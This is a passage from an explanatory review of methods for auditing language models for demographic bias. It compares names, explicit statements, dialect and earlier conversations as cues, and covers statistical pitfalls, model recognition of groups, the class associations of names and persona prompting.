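| Real conversation | −$177 | 0.3 points | **1.3 points** | **1.2 points** |
| Model-written conversation | $276 | **−1.6 points** | −0.3 points | −0.1 points |

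An audit using only names would have found almost no difference here, while one using only explicit statements would have reported that models recommend thousands of dollars more to older users, even though the questions already describe each user's experience. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a stated attribute as a request for a personalized answer. They also suspect that the user's message has more influence than the system prompt because it comes later, but Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues (2025) found more bias when the information was in the system prompt.

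Names also cannot represent every group. Non-binary personas differed significantly from men or women on six of the eight tasks, mostly under explicit statements and sometimes under conversations, but not under either name cue. The researchers had to use unisex names for this group, and most people with unisex names are not non-binary.

### How cues can agree on answers and disagree on gaps

The high correlations and the conflicting gaps are compatible because the correlations mostly reflect differences between questions. Almost any model will recommend a higher salary to a software engineer than to a museum educator, whatever the cue. Suppose each result is the sum of two parts:

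result = typical result for the question + effect of the cue

If the typical results have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the cue effects have one of 3 points, and the effects of two cues are completely unrelated, then:

correlation = 30² / (30² + 3²) = 0.99

Two cues for the same groups can produce gaps with opposite signs. Suppose stating the user's race raises the rate of "yes" by 2 points for Black users and lowers it by 2 for White users, while signaling race through names does the reverse. The gap (Black minus White) is +4 points with explicit statements and −4 with names. But if the rates for individual questions range from 5% to 95%, shifts of 2 points barely change how the questions rank.

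On the salary questions, the raw results for every pair of cues correlated above 0.98, yet the gap between the oldest and youngest users was $7,849 under one cue and $58 under another. A correlation between raw results is therefore poor evidence that two cues would lead to the same conclusion about bias.

It is harder to determine how much the cues truly disagree. Requiring the sets of significant gaps to match exactly is strict, because a gap that is significant under one cue but narrowly misses significance under another counts as a disagreement. Some of the disagreement may also come from how strongly each cue signals the group. For medical care, the gap between Black and White users falls from 8.9 points to 5.3 and then to 1.3 as the cue becomes less explicit, which could be the same effect at different strengths.

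Differences in signal strength can't explain a gap that changes direction between cues. Agreement with Reddit's verdict was 4.0 points lower for Black users than for White users when users stated their race, but 1.2 points higher when the cue was a real conversation. Both gaps were significant. However, the 1.2-point gap comes from only five conversations per persona, so it may reflect those conversations rather than the groups. The study is strong evidence that explicit statements produce larger gaps than names do, but weaker evidence that different cues produce opposite gaps.

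### Comparing shifts from the no-cue baseline

Tonneau and colleagues removed the differences between questions by subtracting each question's no-cue answer before calculating correlations. Their paper has appeared under two titles, *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. It uses 14.8 million prompts and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

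For users of the same race, the shifts under different kinds of cue had an average correlation of 0.66. Names and explicit statements agreed best (0.84), earlier conversations agreed less with the other cues (about 0.7), and dialect agreed least (0.49). For Black and White users under the same cue, the average correlation was 0.98, so changing the kind of cue altered the pattern of answers much more than changing the race did.

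The average salary recommendation also varied with the cue, from about $82,000 to $94,000 in a smaller test of GPT-5.2 with 150 prompts per condition. In the main test, GPT-5.2's recommendations to Black and White users differed by at most 1.8% under any one cue, or about $1,600 on a salary of $90,000.

Tonneau and colleagues interpret the 0.66 as partial convergent validity and the 0.98 as weak discriminant validity. But the 0.98 could also mean that the model treats Black and White users alike. In that case, its answers to them should be similar under any cue, and a good measure should reflect that. To show that a cue fails to distinguish the groups, a researcher would need a question on which the model is known to treat them differently.

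But the 0.98 correlation does not show that the models are fair either, because a constant difference between groups does not affect a correlation. Suppose a cue shifts the rate of "yes" on three questions by −2, 0 and 5 points for White users, and by 3, 5 and 10 points for Black users. The correlation is exactly 1, even though the shift is 5 points higher for Black users on every question.

Both correlations may also be too high because the shifts share a source of error. The no-cue answer to each question comes from only three runs for Llama and OLMo, and one for GPT-5.2. The answer for Black users under a name cue averages over 100 names. Let A and B be the averages under two cues and N the no-cue answer:

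shift under A = A − N

shift under B = B − N

If no cue had any effect, A and B would be almost identical, and both shifts would consist mainly of the chance error in N. They would then correlate at close to 1. So some of the 0.98 correlation between races may come from this shared error, and the real agreement between kinds of cue could be lower than 0.66. Using separate no-cue runs for each shift would remove this problem.

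### How often the direction reverses

Comparing the gap between groups under each cue is more informative, because it removes the shared baseline and any effect that a cue has on everyone. Tonneau and colleagues divided Black users' average outcome by White users' average outcome, so a ratio of 1 means no gap. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios across the cues.

| Model | Medical | Legal | Salary |
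|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.993–1.077 | 0.959–1.024 | 0.999–1.018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983–1.025 | 0.950–1.000 | 0.994–1.015 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.001–1.075 | 0.984–1.063 | 0.920–1.006 |

A result counted as a reversal if two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Reversals occurred in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, and also in 8 of 9 for gender.

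The count overstates the problem because, with so many prompts, a tiny gap can be statistically significant. One of the eight reversals for race involves a ratio that rounds to 1.000. Only three of the nine ranges extend at least 1% from parity in both directions. In one of these, GPT-5.2's legal advice, Black users were about 4% less likely than White users to get a favorable answer under one cue and about 2% more likely under another.

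Tonneau and colleagues also compared each cue's result with the majority result across cues for the same model and task. The conclusions differed 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. They infer that an audit with one cue would get the direction wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. This inference is too strong because they allowed three conclusions (a gap in favor of either group, or no gap), so a cue that missed a gap also counts as disagreeing.

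Dialect disagreed with the majority most often, in 6 of 9 combinations for race, but it is also the least well matched comparison. Its "Black" prompts are rewritten in African American English, while its "White" prompts are the originals with no cue, so any reaction to the rewriting counts as a racial gap. A native speaker reviewed the translations of all 546 phrases used to build the prompts and corrected two. The researchers point out that a matched White dialect would bring its own associations with region and class, but rewording the originals in standard English would still have shown how much of the effect comes from rewriting alone.

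### Whether the model recognizes the group

Cues may disagree because some of them barely reveal the group. Tonneau and colleagues gave each model the same prompts and asked it to label the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often the models labeled a user as Black when the cue was meant to signal a Black user:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
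| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation (two collections) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

These figures help explain why names produce such small gaps. Suppose a model recognizes one in ten Black users as Black from their names and treats the rest as it treats White users. If stating the user's race explicitly produces a 9-point gap, using names would produce a gap of only 0.9 points. Names can signal the group more reliably when other details support them, as in Gaebler and colleagues' job applications, where the models usually identified the intended group.

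Neplenbroek and colleagues found that even a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, has trouble inferring users' attributes from earlier conversations. When asked to guess seven attributes of the people behind 7,481 real conversations, it did better than always naming the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. A gap between racial groups in a test based on conversations is therefore unlikely to come from the model working out each user's race.

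A cue can still affect a model's answers when the model rarely recognizes the group from it. OLMo never labeled a dialect user as Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other models' answers did, and its salary recommendations were 8% lower for dialect users. It must have reacted to the language itself. The label a model gives a user when asked may also differ from whatever influences its advice, so recognition rates are only a rough guide to what the model has inferred.

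### What else changes with the cue

Every cue also changes the prompt in ways unrelated to the group. Tonneau and colleagues measured reading level with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the US school grade needed to understand a text. Compared with no cue, an earlier conversation raised the level by about five grades, an explicit statement raised it by 1.6, and dialect lowered it by 0.7.

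Reading level significantly predicted the answers for every model and task, but not in a consistent direction. Each additional grade was associated with a salary recommendation $400 higher from OLMo and $254 lower from GPT-5.2. A conversation adds five grades, which corresponds to about $2,000 more from OLMo and $1,300 less from GPT-5.2. Reading level itself may not cause these differences, because prompts with a conversation are also four to seven times as long as those without a cue, and more positive in tone. Reading level and race together explained less than 5% of the remaining variation in Llama's answers.

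Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the topic of a conversation predicts advice better than the user's group does, and that groups choose different topics. Women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and models gave more liberal answers to political questions after such conversations. Other effects of topic are hard to explain. Users who had discussed pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. After a conversation about abortion, Gemma gave more favorable legal advice and Qwen gave less favorable advice.

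Researchers can hold the topic fixed by matching conversations that began with the same request, as Tonneau and colleagues did in one of their two collections. This is the better design for testing whether models react to how people write. But it excludes real differences in what groups ask about, so it may underestimate the gap that users experience.

### Names and social class

Names are short and easy to swap, but they often suggest social class as well as race. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, used New York birth records to find names that separate the two. About 92% of boys named DaQuan and 92% of boys named Jabari have Black mothers, but 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris'.

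Gaddis then asked thousands of Americans which race they associated with different names. They were less likely to recognize a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers often gave it to their children (such as Jalen or Nia) than if less educated Black mothers did (such as DaShawn or Tanisha). This makes it hard for auditors to find names that clearly signal that a person is Black without also suggesting a poorer background.

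In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) ran five surveys in which 11,530 Americans judged people's likely education, income or social class from their names, using 1,000 names in total. Respondents ranked people with White and Asian names highest, followed by those with Black names and then those with Hispanic names. In one survey that also stated the person's education, respondents still assigned people with Black names to a lower class than people with White names, although the gap was much smaller when the person had an Ivy League degree.

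Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that the employers in their résumé experiment inferred class from names. Both results may be right. People who can guess a stranger's class from a name when asked in a survey may not think about class when reading a résumé that lists jobs and qualifications.

Neither study tested a language model. An auditor can control for the class associations of names by asking the model under test to guess the income and education of people with each name, then choosing names for which the guesses match. Without this check, a lower salary recommendation for Tanisha than for Molly could be a response to race, class or both.

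Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, raise scientific and ethical objections to treating a personal name as evidence of someone's demographic group.

### Whether a swap can isolate race

The class associations of names are one example of a more general problem. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu have argued that no swap can isolate race. In their view, the neighborhoods, schools, names and treatment by others that go with a person's race are part of what it means to belong to a racial group in a particular society. If a researcher held all of these fixed and changed only race, as an audit is supposed to do, there would be no effect left to measure. Deciding which ones to hold fixed is then a moral judgment about what fair treatment requires.

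Choosing names with equal class associations removes part of the discrimination that an audit is meant to find. A researcher might choose such names to isolate the effect of race, but assuming that a Black stranger is poor is itself a racial stereotype, and these names prevent that assumption.

A common reply is that an audit can change a signal of race, such as a name, and measure how the model responds, without needing to change anyone's race. Tonneau and colleagues similarly argue that apparent effects of race or gender are better understood as responses to particular names, dialects or ways of talking. On this view, it is unsurprising that different cues for the same group give different results, because each result measures the response to a different signal.

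This reply keeps the experiment valid but narrows its conclusion. If a model recommends lower salaries to users named Tanisha, those users are worse off whether the model is reacting to race or to class. But the result does not show how the model treats Black users in general, because most of them have other names. In Gaddis's New York data, only 18.9% of Black children had a name that was more common among Black mothers than among White ones.

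To get from a signal to a group, a researcher has to know how often members of the group send the signal. Suppose a distinctively Black name lowers a salary recommendation by $1,000 and has no effect when the chatbot doesn't know it. If 19% of Black users have such a name, and the chatbot knows the user's name in 15% of chats, as ChatGPT did at the time of Eloundou and colleagues' study, the average loss is:

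$1,000 × 0.19 × 0.15 = $28.50

The average is small because about 97% of chats are unaffected, but in the other 3% the user loses the full $1,000. Similar calculations for dialect and conversation topics would need data on how people in each group talk to chatbots.

### Choosing realistic cues

Weeber and colleagues consider real conversations the most realistic cue, since every message after a user's first has an earlier conversation behind it. They consider explicit statements less natural and warn that these may exaggerate the effect of demographics on ordinary users.

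How unnatural it is to state one's identity explicitly depends on the subject. The researchers removed the writer's age and gender, given in forms such as "23F", from the Reddit posts in their own study before testing because these details appeared so often. A person who asks about chest pain also has good reason to mention being 60. For such questions, the large gaps found with explicit statements may be the relevant ones.

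The conversations are not entirely natural either. Kearney, Weeber, Tonneau and their colleagues all used PRISM, a collection in which most conversations come from paid participants whom the organizers had asked to discuss their values or something controversial. The researchers then added an unrelated question about salary or symptoms.

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) signals a person's group by describing a characteristic associated with it, such as wrinkles for old age. This avoids names and labels, but the characteristic may have other associations. Wrinkles could also suggest years of outdoor work, for example.

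Since each cue has different weaknesses, Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic ones and reporting the result for each, along with the range. Reporting separate results is better than averaging them, because gaps of +4 and −4 points would average to zero. They also recommend checking beforehand whether the model recognizes the group from each cue and what else the cue changes. An auditor testing a particular product can start with the cues that product receives. If a chatbot stores users' names but not their earlier conversations, names are the more relevant cue, even if they produce smaller gaps.

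### Models told to play a persona

The choice of cue also matters when the model plays the persona. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five models write self-descriptions as people from 15 combinations of race and gender. They signaled the group with a title and last name ("Ms. Garcia"), an ordinary description ("a Hispanic woman") or a form-like label ("a person of gender 'female'"). They also varied the instruction, using a direct order, a request to think of such a person, or an interview in which the persona had already answered questions about race and gender.

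Names and interviews produced the least stereotyped texts. With explicit descriptions, models more often used words such as "resilience" and "strength" for Black personas, and sometimes wrote Hispanic personas' self-descriptions in a language other than English. They almost never switched language when given names. An audit that used only explicit descriptions would therefore have found more stereotyping in the same models than one that used names or interviews.

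Less stereotyping does not necessarily make a simulation more accurate. Lutz and colleagues also compared the personas' survey answers with those of real Americans from the same groups. For OLMo 2 7B, the model that matched people best, the interview format reduced the average distance between simulated and real answers from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt described the group explicitly. When a name indicated the group, the distance was 0.14 in every format. One possible reason is that the models did not always recognize the group from the name. They sometimes treated a last name common among Black Americans as French, and described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris.
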